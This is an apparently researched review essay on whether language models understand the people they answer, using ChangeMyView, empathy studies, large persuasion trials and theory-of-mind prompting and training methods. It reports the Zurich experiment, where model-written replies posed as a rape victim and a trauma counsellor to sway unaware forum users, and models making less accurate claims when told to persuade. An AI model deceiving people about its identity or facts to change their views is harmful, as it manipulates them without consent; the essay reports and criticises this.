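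The first row of results exaggerates the difference somewhat. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays to one representative argument before comparing the models, which removed its less typical answers, but they kept every human writer's argument. The newspaper also invited its writers, presumably to get a range of views, whereas people who reply on ChangeMyView choose to take part and may repeat each other more. Still, the study's design alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the models' supporting arguments were also much less varied.

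Memorised debates don't explain the models' lower variety either. In six recent forums from another magazine, *Boston Review*, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% for the models.

Asking models for diverse essays increased their variety, but they still missed many of the arguments people made. Gemini's diverse essays had more unique arguments than people's, yet a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments found in the human essays. The five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people shared and 67.8% of those that only one person made. In the cleanliness debate, for example, they rarely made one writer's point that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

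Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit. Their strongest rewordings of the prompt, one of which asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. The lack of variety therefore depends partly on the prompt, but a better prompt doesn't remove it.

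The last row of the table is the most relevant to understanding a person. Each model received an individual writer's position, background and tone, but its supporting arguments still overlapped heavily from one writer to the next. The models tended to make general points that would suit almost anyone, such as what "research indicates", while people more often named a case, such as Hurricane Sandy. On the family loans post, the equivalent would be saying "clear boundaries protect relationships" instead of asking why the brother stopped paying. The models made little use of the details about each writer, but this is only indirect evidence about replies, because the prompts described the writer, not a reader.

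Training may encourage models to use common arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, and all of them tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. Two were reward models, which learn from human preferences and whose scores developers can use to train other models. One of these, Skywork-Reward-V2, favoured the common argument in 74.7% of debates when comparing human essays. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid unusual arguments, although the study didn't train any models to check.

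Models with similar ideas can still write in different styles. A 2025 article in Scientific American describes each chatbot as having its own idiolect, a way of using language that is distinctive to one speaker. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier could usually distinguish GPT-4o models from Llama models, and tuned Llama models from untuned ones. Several models could all recommend a written contract in response to the same post, but in recognisably different voices.

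### Rated empathy and AI labels

Readers often find model replies more empathetic than human ones, as long as they don't know who wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and then showed them a reply by a person or by Microsoft's Bing Chat. They varied whether the reply was labeled as human or AI, regardless of who had written it. People felt more heard by Bing Chat's replies than by human ones, but less heard when a reply was labeled as AI.

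*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote all the replies, and only the stated author differed. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that a supposedly human author had used AI. The effect of the stated author came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, which makes sense if people value the feeling behind such words.

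In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders even when they knew which were which. This is consistent with the label effect Rubin and colleagues found using identical texts, because the texts in Ovsyannikova's study differed, and readers' preference for a text can outweigh their dislike of its label. The raters were also judging replies to other people, and Kumar and colleagues found that outside judges of supportive messages can disagree sharply with the recipients.

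Labels seem to affect how people judge arguments as well as comforting messages. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* reports that people who knew or suspected they were debating an AI were more critical of its arguments. When a comparison labels the text, the ratings therefore reflect what people think of AI as well as the text itself.

High ratings don't show that a reply was written with a particular person in mind. Yin and colleagues found that Bing Chat was also better than people at detecting the writers' emotions, which is some evidence that its replies were written with those writers in mind. But a reply can also get high ratings because of its wording. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that this happened in an experiment where people compared GPT-4's answers to moral questions with those of university students.

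Someone who rates a single reply can't see how many others begin the same way, so "I understand your perspective" may sound attentive to each poster who receives it. Researchers could test whether a model's reply is specific to one poster by showing it to another with a similar problem. "It sounds as though this has been painful" would probably please both, but a line about a brother who only talks about the weather would make sense only to the poster who described him.

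## Whether model replies change people's minds, and why

A reader can find a reply warm and well argued and still keep the same opinion. On ChangeMyView, researchers have measured persuasion by asking outsiders to grade replies and by counting deltas, which original posters award to replies that change their view. Model replies score higher than the average human reply on both measures, but it's much less clear that they do so because the models understand the poster.

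### OpenAI's tests on ChangeMyView posts

OpenAI used the forum to check whether its models were becoming persuasive enough to be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025), the company collected posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models answer the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with a reply by a person or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI turned 3,000 of these evaluations into a single figure for each model:

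percentile = chance that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80% to 90%. OpenAI thought clearly superhuman performance would require a score well above 95%.

The evaluators were not the posters whose views the replies were meant to change, so they may have rewarded thorough replies that the posters would have found irrelevant. The same may be true of Dönmez and Falenska's crowdworkers, who also preferred the model replies.

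These models are now old. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the policy that these tests served. It now addresses that risk through measures such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

### The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich answered 1,061 ChangeMyView posts with replies written by models, without telling the posters they were part of an experiment. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract the team wrote while the experiment was running, covers the 478 posts that were not later deleted.

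For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after about 15 minutes. The team assigned each post at random to one of three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post's title and text. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The community version was GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas, so that it would write like successful members of the forum.

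| Who wrote the reply | Replies that won a delta (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model, personalised | 18.0 | 13 to 25 |
| Model, generic | 16.8 | 12 to 23 |
| Model, community version | 9.0 | 5 to 14 |
| Forum users | 2.7 | 2 to 3 |

The average comment on the forum is easy to beat, since many are careless or arrive late. The team therefore also compared the models with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic version won deltas more often than 98.7% of these users, and more often than 96.5% of those who had earned 30 deltas before that year began. Replying quickly must have helped, but the team reports that the results held after accounting for reply speed.

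Leaving out more than half of the posts is a bigger worry, because people who delete a post may have been harder to persuade. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, though some of the comments were presumably follow-ups in the same discussion. If each delta came from a different post, the models received a delta on about 13% of all 1,061 posts. The average for the remaining posts was about 15%, so the deletions probably don't explain the result.

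The team trained the community version to write like people who had won deltas, but it won about half as many deltas as the generic version. The comparison is imperfect because the generic replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Still, a study that scored these replies by their similarity to winning human comments might well have ranked the versions in the wrong order.

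The accounts also lied about who they were. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, mentions models posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A claim of personal experience may persuade a poster whether or not the person making it has understood the post. The abstract doesn't report how many of the deltas went to replies like these, so it's unclear how much the lies contributed.

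Linch also contrasts the generic version's 98th-percentile rank with GPT-4o's score of about 78% in an earlier OpenAI test, and takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate models. But the two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI ranked single replies, whereas the Zurich team ranked people by their average success. Anyone's replies vary in quality, so a writer who beats 78% of individual replies on average might outrank nearly every other writer.

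When the team disclosed the experiment, the forum's moderators called it "psychological manipulation" (Dataconomy, 2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers defended the work by citing its potential benefits. According to their abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content before posting, so comments that used false identities passed that check.

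The posters had agreed to hear arguments from strangers, but not to take part in research or to have a model profile them from their comment history. According to The Decoder, the team abandoned the study after the backlash. The short abstract leaves out details such as which replies contained lies.

### Trials against expert persuaders

Evidence on newer models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026. Its four experiments cover 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 paid online participants, who took part with informed consent. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The measure was:

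effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after a chat on a neutral topic

The researchers adjusted this for people's starting views. They sought strong human opponents. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of finishers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

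| Human persuaders | Number of people | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' 1.0-point gain from coaching could easily be due to chance. The size of the AI's lead over uncoached debaters depends on the analysis, but the lead is clear either way. It is 6.0 points when the researchers pool the first two experiments. No individual human persuader in those experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group of persuaders.

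The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Linch objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations, and the researchers accept that the stakes were low.

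Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to the charity. A delta records the poster's view at the time, so the effect of a forum reply that wins one might fade just as much.

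This lead over people seems to be recent. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 review that found models and people about equally persuasive on average across seven earlier studies. Results varied with the model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. A forum reply usually begins as a single message, so models may have a smaller lead there than in long chats.

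### Length, speed and the number of claims

In the first experiment, elite debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message. The models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to human length and speed, with averages of 55 words and 92 seconds per message. These restricted models only tied with the coached debaters and did 4.2 points worse than unrestricted models. Their conversations lasted just as long, so the loss did not come from people leaving early.

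The researchers attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for claim density, they found no significant difference in persuasive effect between people and models.

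The restriction is good evidence that length and speed matter, because the researchers assigned it at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because it changed words, waiting time and claims together. The number of claims also doesn't explain why the restricted models, which made 12, did no better than the coached debaters. Coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The debaters may have got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing claims that suited the person they were talking to.

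Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already tested the role of information more directly. They had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, and randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

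Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two of the strategies that depend most on the listener, did worse than the basic prompt. In moral reframing, the persuader argues from values the listener already holds. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. The models may have carried these strategies out badly, but instructing them to attend to the listener did not help them persuade.

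When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. People also hardly noticed inaccuracy in the 2026 experiments, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

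Newer models may make more claims by default. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 persuasion prompt with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study.

It isn't known why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case. The 2026 researchers also raise a third possibility, that more claims make it more likely the listener will find one that suits them. A persuader could then succeed without understanding the listener. Someone answering the post about family loans could mention contracts, deposits, resentment, siblings who stop speaking and twenty other things, and the remark about siblings could persuade the poster even if the writer didn't know it mattered most.

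### Whether people felt understood

After each conversation, participants in the 2026 experiments rated their partner on several questions, including whether they had felt understood. Restricting the models' replies to human length and speed lowered this rating by 6.8 points out of 100. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned fell by almost 12 points each. Participants rated the restricted models 7.5 points higher on seeming human.

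The researchers took this to mean that the restriction mainly removed information and did less damage to rapport. People felt less understood by the restricted models, even though these were just as able as the unrestricted ones to work out what someone thought. Part of the drop may reflect a real loss of attention to the individual, since short messages leave less room to acknowledge what a person has written. But some of it could reflect the generally good impression made by a full, fast answer, in which case the rating partly measures how much the model wrote.

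The donation experiment gives some support to the idea that a good overall impression raises people's ratings of specific qualities. People rated Claude above the canvassers on empathy and on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. The researchers suspect that people who felt convinced gave higher ratings on everything.

Human persuaders did no better when they relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts. They reported doing so in 71% of their conversations, and the AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points. This is only a correlation, because persuaders chose their own approach and described it afterwards. Someone might have turned to listening because the facts weren't working.

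It also matters that every conversation was between strangers and that most were about policy. New facts may change a person's view on a tax proposal, but the poster who won't lend to family already has all the facts about the brother. The 2026 researchers cite other work of their own in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so facts have a limited advantage even within politics.

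### Personalisation

If understanding a reader makes a reply more persuasive, information about the reader ought to help. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations labelled with such information, along with nine personal and political details such as age and party. They also had a separate model use all of this information to pick the most promising reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of their studies. The instruction to use facts added 2.29 points.

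This test is fairly relevant to ChangeMyView because the written explanation is much like a short forum post. The models without the explanation still read whatever the participant typed during the chat, so the 0.43 points measure the value of having these details in advance. A model that has to answer in one message can't pick them up along the way, so it might gain more from having them at the start.

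Other trials have found larger effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes 2024 work by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched its messages to people's psychological profiles. Readers found the tailored messages more persuasive, and the messages had more influence on their willingness to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but notes that other large studies found little benefit over a strong generic prompt. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that customised and interactive AI messages were much more persuasive than a single generic message.

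*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because studies use "personalisation" to mean very different things. Some researchers give the model a person's age and politics, while others give it a personality profile or a set of moral values, which may be more useful. This seems right, and it fits the Zurich result, where giving the model a poster's demographics added a statistically insignificant 1.2 percentage points. The generic version could already read in the post that the brother now talks only about the weather, which a model couldn't learn from the poster's age and location.

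Some of the disagreement may also come from what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which varying a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated. Readers could likewise rate a message that seems written for them more highly than its effect on them justifies.

### From persuading to understanding

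These results can suggest a simple argument. Models change people's minds, changing someone's mind requires understanding them, and so models must understand people.

Language models change people's minds in typed conversations with paid participants, although most of the change disappears within months. The Zurich experiment suggests that they also change the minds of unpaid forum users, but the doubts about lies and deleted posts apply to that result.

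Persuasion does not require understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. This implies that each model's message alone moved readers by about 7 points, even though a fixed message can't respond to what the reader thinks. In MindGames, o3 also persuaded people, despite failing the hidden version of the game against the bot.

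Someone could defend the weaker premise that understanding makes one persuader better than another. Conversation changed people's minds more than the fixed message did, perhaps partly because the model answered the doubts they raised. To answer a doubt, it has to keep some track of what the other person believes. A count of claims can't rule this out, because it doesn't record whether the claims were relevant to the listener.

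The small effect of personalisation has several possible explanations. Knowing the reader may matter little in political persuasion, the models may have failed to use the information they were given, as they often do on applied questions, or they may have already learned enough from the chat. The human conversations give some support to the first explanation, since people who said they relied on values or listening did no better either.

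A more direct test would be to give a new participant the messages a model had written to somebody else on the same issue, edited only so that they still made sense, and compare the effect with that of a live conversation of the same length. If the reused messages worked nearly as well, tailoring replies to the individual could not have contributed much.

A reply that fails to persuade doesn't show a lack of understanding either. A model might understand exactly why the poster doesn't want to lend to the sister and conclude that the poster is right.

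### Arguing back less with an AI

Language models may change people's minds partly because people behave differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

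Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, many described it as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having one that somebody had programmed in. They would have defended their position to another person, and doing so might have kept them from changing their minds.

Both groups received replies from a model, so the difference between them can't be due to how well the model understood the participants. Believing that one is talking to a model doesn't explain the Zurich result, since those posters thought they were answering people. That belief could have affected the 2026 experiments if participants guessed that they were talking to a model, which the long, instant replies would have made easier.

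The finding seems to conflict with the harsher judgement of AI arguments in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. Both could be true, since a person can think poorly of an argument and still not bother to answer it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it intends to persuade them.

### Persuasion outside paid studies

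Participants in the large trials were paid to complete a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, which most people would not otherwise do. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. The saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

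Tadepalli goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Linch reaches a milder conclusion, placing AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in contrived settings.

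The Zurich experiment is an exception to Tadepalli's claim. The posters were real and unpaid, and the models changed some of their minds. But it is a special case, because people on ChangeMyView have already done what Simon thinks is the hard part by writing out their view and asking strangers to argue with it. The result is good evidence about replies on that forum, but much weaker evidence about whether a model could persuade someone who was scrolling past.

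The lack of visible cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Zurich team, in four months of posting, no forum user raised a concern that AI had written the comments, and the experiment came to light because the team disclosed it. AISI lists reports of real attempts at influence, including extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment, but adds that these reports don't show how well the attempts work.

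## Prompts and training that add information about the reader

In the 2024 ChangeMyView study, models scored better when the prompt named the poster's emotion and intention, but it wasn't clear why. Other researchers have tried to make models consider the other person by restructuring the prompt, having the model keep notes on that person, or training it. They usually report an improvement but rarely had people judge the results.

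### Taking the person's perspective first

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, a method that splits a question about someone's beliefs into two prompts. In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and a customer gets the drink. Asked which drink the woman thinks the customer got, models often name the oat milk drink. SimToM's first prompt contains the story and asks which events the woman knows about. The second contains only those events and the original question, so the model answers without seeing the swap.

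The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions that two models answered correctly on two multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Test | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | BigToM | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | ToMi | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | BigToM | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4 | ToMi | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, whose stories it had helped write. Its 62-point gain on ToMi is harder to interpret because it started at 25.5% on questions that all had two options, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 must have either favored the wrong answer or often declined to choose, and some of the gain may come from correcting that.

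When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt, GPT-3.5's score fell to 50.8% on BigToM and 58.8% on ToMi. When they kept two prompts but asked for general reasoning in the first, it fell to 37.3% and 31.8%, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the gain. They also paid four people to write out what each character knew. With these descriptions, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both tests, so most of its remaining errors came from misjudging what the character knew.

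This method suits stories in which the reader knows more than the character. In a forum post, the poster usually knows far more than the person replying, so there is nothing to delete. To see how the method handles such cases, Wilf and colleagues looked at 30 questions about everyday situations. In one, a blogger wondered why a love interest hadn't answered a message, and GPT-3.5 correctly inferred from a passing mention of studying that the person might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it made things up, once building a detailed perspective on a premise that wasn't in the text. With the family loans post, the perspective step could produce "hurt that the brother avoids the subject" or an invented history of parental favouritism.

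Later results with SimToM are weaker. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tried it on three small models. On OpenToM, two models' scores rose by about five points and the third's fell slightly. On HiToM, no score rose by more than half a point. But this version kept the full story in the second prompt, including the misleading events.

### Writing notes on the other person before replying

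A model writing free text can first write down what the other person believes, wants and feels, then write its reply with those notes in the prompt. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this on Sotopia, the test in which simulated characters pursue private goals. In one scene, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep.

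On the hardest scenes, notes raised the average score of GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, from 3.80 to 4.46. This average combines how far the characters achieved their goals (0 to 10), what they learned (0 to 10) and how their relationship fared (−5 to 5). The relationship score rose from 0.77 to 1.51. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 3.35 to 4.18 on the same scenes, but only from 4.62 to 4.74 across the full set.

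GPT-5-mini judged these conversations. People who checked its explanations found 93.3% of them valid, but they did not score the conversations. The same model also played both characters, and the score is the average for the pair. Two agents that both take notes may reach a compromise more easily than a pair in which only one does.

A further step is to check the draft against the notes. If the notes for the family loans post read "hurt about the brother, wants a fair way to refuse the sister", the check would be whether the draft helps the poster refuse the sister without offending her. Indirect evidence suggests this could work. Sun and colleagues, who trained a small model with written criticism, had it write a draft, get a critique from another model and try again. On Sotopia, the second attempts consistently scored higher than the drafts.

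However, the critic knew the scoring criteria, so this doesn't show that a model could find the same faults by comparing its draft with its own guesses. If those guesses are wrong, the comparison could make the reply worse, because the model would remove whatever didn't fit them.

### Agents that revise their picture of the other person

In a conversation, a model can test its guesses against what the other person says next. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, built an agent that does this in the following steps:

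1. It writes three guesses about the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, with a confidence level for each.
2. It uses the guess it is most confident in to write a message and to predict the partner's answer.
3. When the real answer arrives, it scores the prediction's similarity to it from 0 to 1.
4. It considers what the partner would have said if the guess were wrong, and scores that alternative as well.
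5. It keeps or revises its guesses depending on how the two scores compare.

Suppose the agent guesses that the person who posted about family loans is mainly worried about losing money. It would then predict that the person will show some interest in a written contract. If the person replies, "I told you, it isn't about the money", the prediction was wrong, and the agent should be less confident in its guess.

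Yang and colleagues ran conversations in which one agent tried to comfort or persuade another. With GPT-4, an agent that kept no model of its partner succeeded in 43% of the comforting conversations and 45% of the persuasive ones, and the full method raised both to 55%. If each figure comes from 100 conversations, as the setup suggests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. An agent that revised its guesses without considering the alternative in step 4 succeeded in 51% of the comforting conversations but only 41% of the persuasive ones, a lower share than the agent with no model.

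The definition of success is also odd. A conversation counted as a success when the partner, also a language model, judged that the agent understood its state of mind. Even in the persuasion task, the agent could succeed without persuading the partner.

Three people checked the agent's guesses against the partner's initial state of mind. In persuasive conversations, GPT-4's guesses about beliefs had a precision of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for an agent that kept a single guess. In comforting conversations, its guesses about intentions were less precise than that agent's (0.33 versus 0.41). A guess counted as a match if its average rating was above 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 5, which is a very low threshold unless it is a misprint.

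### Training on guesses that lead to good outcomes

Hwang and colleagues also trained models to write better notes. Partway through a conversation, the model wrote two sets of notes and two possible messages for each set. The researchers simulated up to four further turns after each message, and another model scored both characters' progress towards their goals. The researchers then trained the original model on the notes and messages that had led to the best results.

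On the hardest scenes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.58 untrained and 3.15 when prompted to write notes. It scored 3.13 after training on the messages alone and 4.10 after training on both notes and messages. Practice on successful conversations therefore wasn't enough to produce the full gain. But the messages-only version also wrote less before each turn, so some of the difference could come from the extra thinking done by the version trained on both.

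This training selects useful notes whether or not they are correct, so it keeps a false guess about the partner if that guess leads to a tactful message. The trained 3B model also wrote more about intentions and less about emotions than the same model did with only a prompt. That may help in a negotiation, but it could be a disadvantage when replying to a poster who is hurt and partly denies it.

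### Training persuaders to anticipate objections

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained persuader models on topics from ChangeMyView. Before each turn, the persuader lists three claims that would support the other side. A separate small classifier predicts from the conversation how strongly the partner agrees with each claim. The claims and predictions go into the persuader's prompt. For the family loans post, one line of the prompt might be "A loan changes how relatives talk to each other (agreement 8/8)".

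The partner is a language model, which rates the persuader's claim and its opposite from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues combine the ratings because models sometimes agree with both:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) ÷ 8

When agreement rises, the persuader's main reward is:

reward = rise in agreement ÷ (1 − agreement before the turn)

A rise in agreement from 0.50 to 0.75 scores 0.50, while an equal rise from 0.25 to 0.50 scores 0.33. The researchers give more weight to gains at higher levels of agreement because they expect them to be harder to achieve.

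The table shows how far different versions of a small persuader, Qwen2.5-3B, moved a Qwen2.5-7B partner, averaged over three sets of topics.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.4 |
| Trained, no information about the partner | 14.7 |
| Trained with predicted objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with objections and predicted attitudes | 19.2 |
| Trained with objections and true attitudes | 19.4 |

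Listing objections without knowing which ones the partner held worked less well than ordinary training. This seems plausible for people too, since answering objections a reader never had can be tiresome. The improvement came from adding the partner's attitudes, and removing all the added information from the fully trained persuader's prompt cut its result from 19.2 to 14.5.

Across two persuaders, three partners and three sets of topics, the full version did better than the one with ordinary training in 13 of 18 comparisons. But with Llama-3.1-8B as the partner, the full version of the Qwen persuader did worse on all three sets of topics.

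These tests did not measure whether human readers changed their minds. Experts read 100 of the conversations and inferred the partner's final attitude from what it had said, and their inferences matched the partner's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings fit the conversations, but not that the same arguments would persuade a person. They may not, because in the large British trials, details about the listener made little difference to how much models persuaded people.

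### Training with written criticism

A numerical reward can indicate that a model's reply was poor, but not why. Sun and colleagues therefore trained their model on its drafts and on the second attempts it wrote after reading a critique, so that it would learn to write the better version without the critique. In one practice scene, the model had to sell something to Samuel for at least $17.30. Early in training, the critique was about cutting remarks such as "Don't waste my time again". Later, it was about the seller's continued failure to find out whether Samuel was refusing because of the price, the structure of the deal or a lack of trust.

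The researchers tested the models on ten tasks, including theory of mind questions, role play and simulated chatbot users. The 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.533. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the numerical reward, raised this to 0.678, and written criticism raised it to 0.726. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.663. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from practising the tasks, and the rest came from the written criticism.

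Adding written criticism to ordinary training raised scores by only 0.01 on two of the three theory of mind tests, but by 0.11 on the third, ToMi, from 0.82 to 0.93. The researchers sampled 100 items for many of the tests, so a difference of 0.01 may be a single answer. The theory of mind tests mostly have fixed answers, while language models graded the conversations. The training also aimed to make the model act like a person, which is a different skill from responding well to people.

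### What a gain proves

As with the labels in the 2024 study, an improvement could mean that the model had failed to infer the poster's feelings, had inferred them but not used them, or had merely benefited from a longer prompt. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only the added text.

| Text added to the family loans prompt | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer to "How does the poster feel?" | The model could infer the feeling but wasn't using it |
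| The poster's own account of the feeling | The model had failed to infer it, if this helps more than its own answer |
| A wrong account ("pleased with how the van loan went") | Any mention of feelings helps, whether or not it is true |
| A true account of a different poster's feelings | The content doesn't need to be about this person |
| Equally long text about something else, such as the forum's rules | A longer prompt helps |

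Reminding GPT-4o of its own earlier answer on SimpleToM raised its score on predicting behaviour by 33 points, according to figures quoted in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, though the reminder also hinted at what the test was about.

*DialToM* (2026) uses two multiple-choice tasks as another way to separate inferring mental states from using them. In one, the model reads a conversation and identifies a person's state of mind. In the other, it receives a profile of that person's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, without the conversation, and chooses the continuation that fits the profile. A model that fails only the second task has trouble using mental states even when they are supplied.

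Han and colleagues compared a prompt that gave the model its partner's predicted objections and attitudes with one that only encouraged longer thinking. For untrained models, the two were about equally useful. GPT-4o moved its partner by 10.2 points with the ordinary prompt, 12.1 with longer thinking and 11.7 with the partner information. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 11.4, 11.5 and 11.3. Because longer thinking helped GPT-4o about as much as the partner information did, its gain with that information doesn't show that it was using what it knew about its partner.

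*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tests something close to the irrelevant-text control by giving models a few example questions with answers before the real question. On HiToM, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 41.4% to 60.3% when the examples were about the same story, but only to 42.5% when they were about other stories, so nearly all of the benefit came from facts about that story. On DynToM, the same model improved from 19.7% to 32.6% with examples from the same story and to 30.4% with unrelated ones, so most of the benefit there came from seeing how such questions work.

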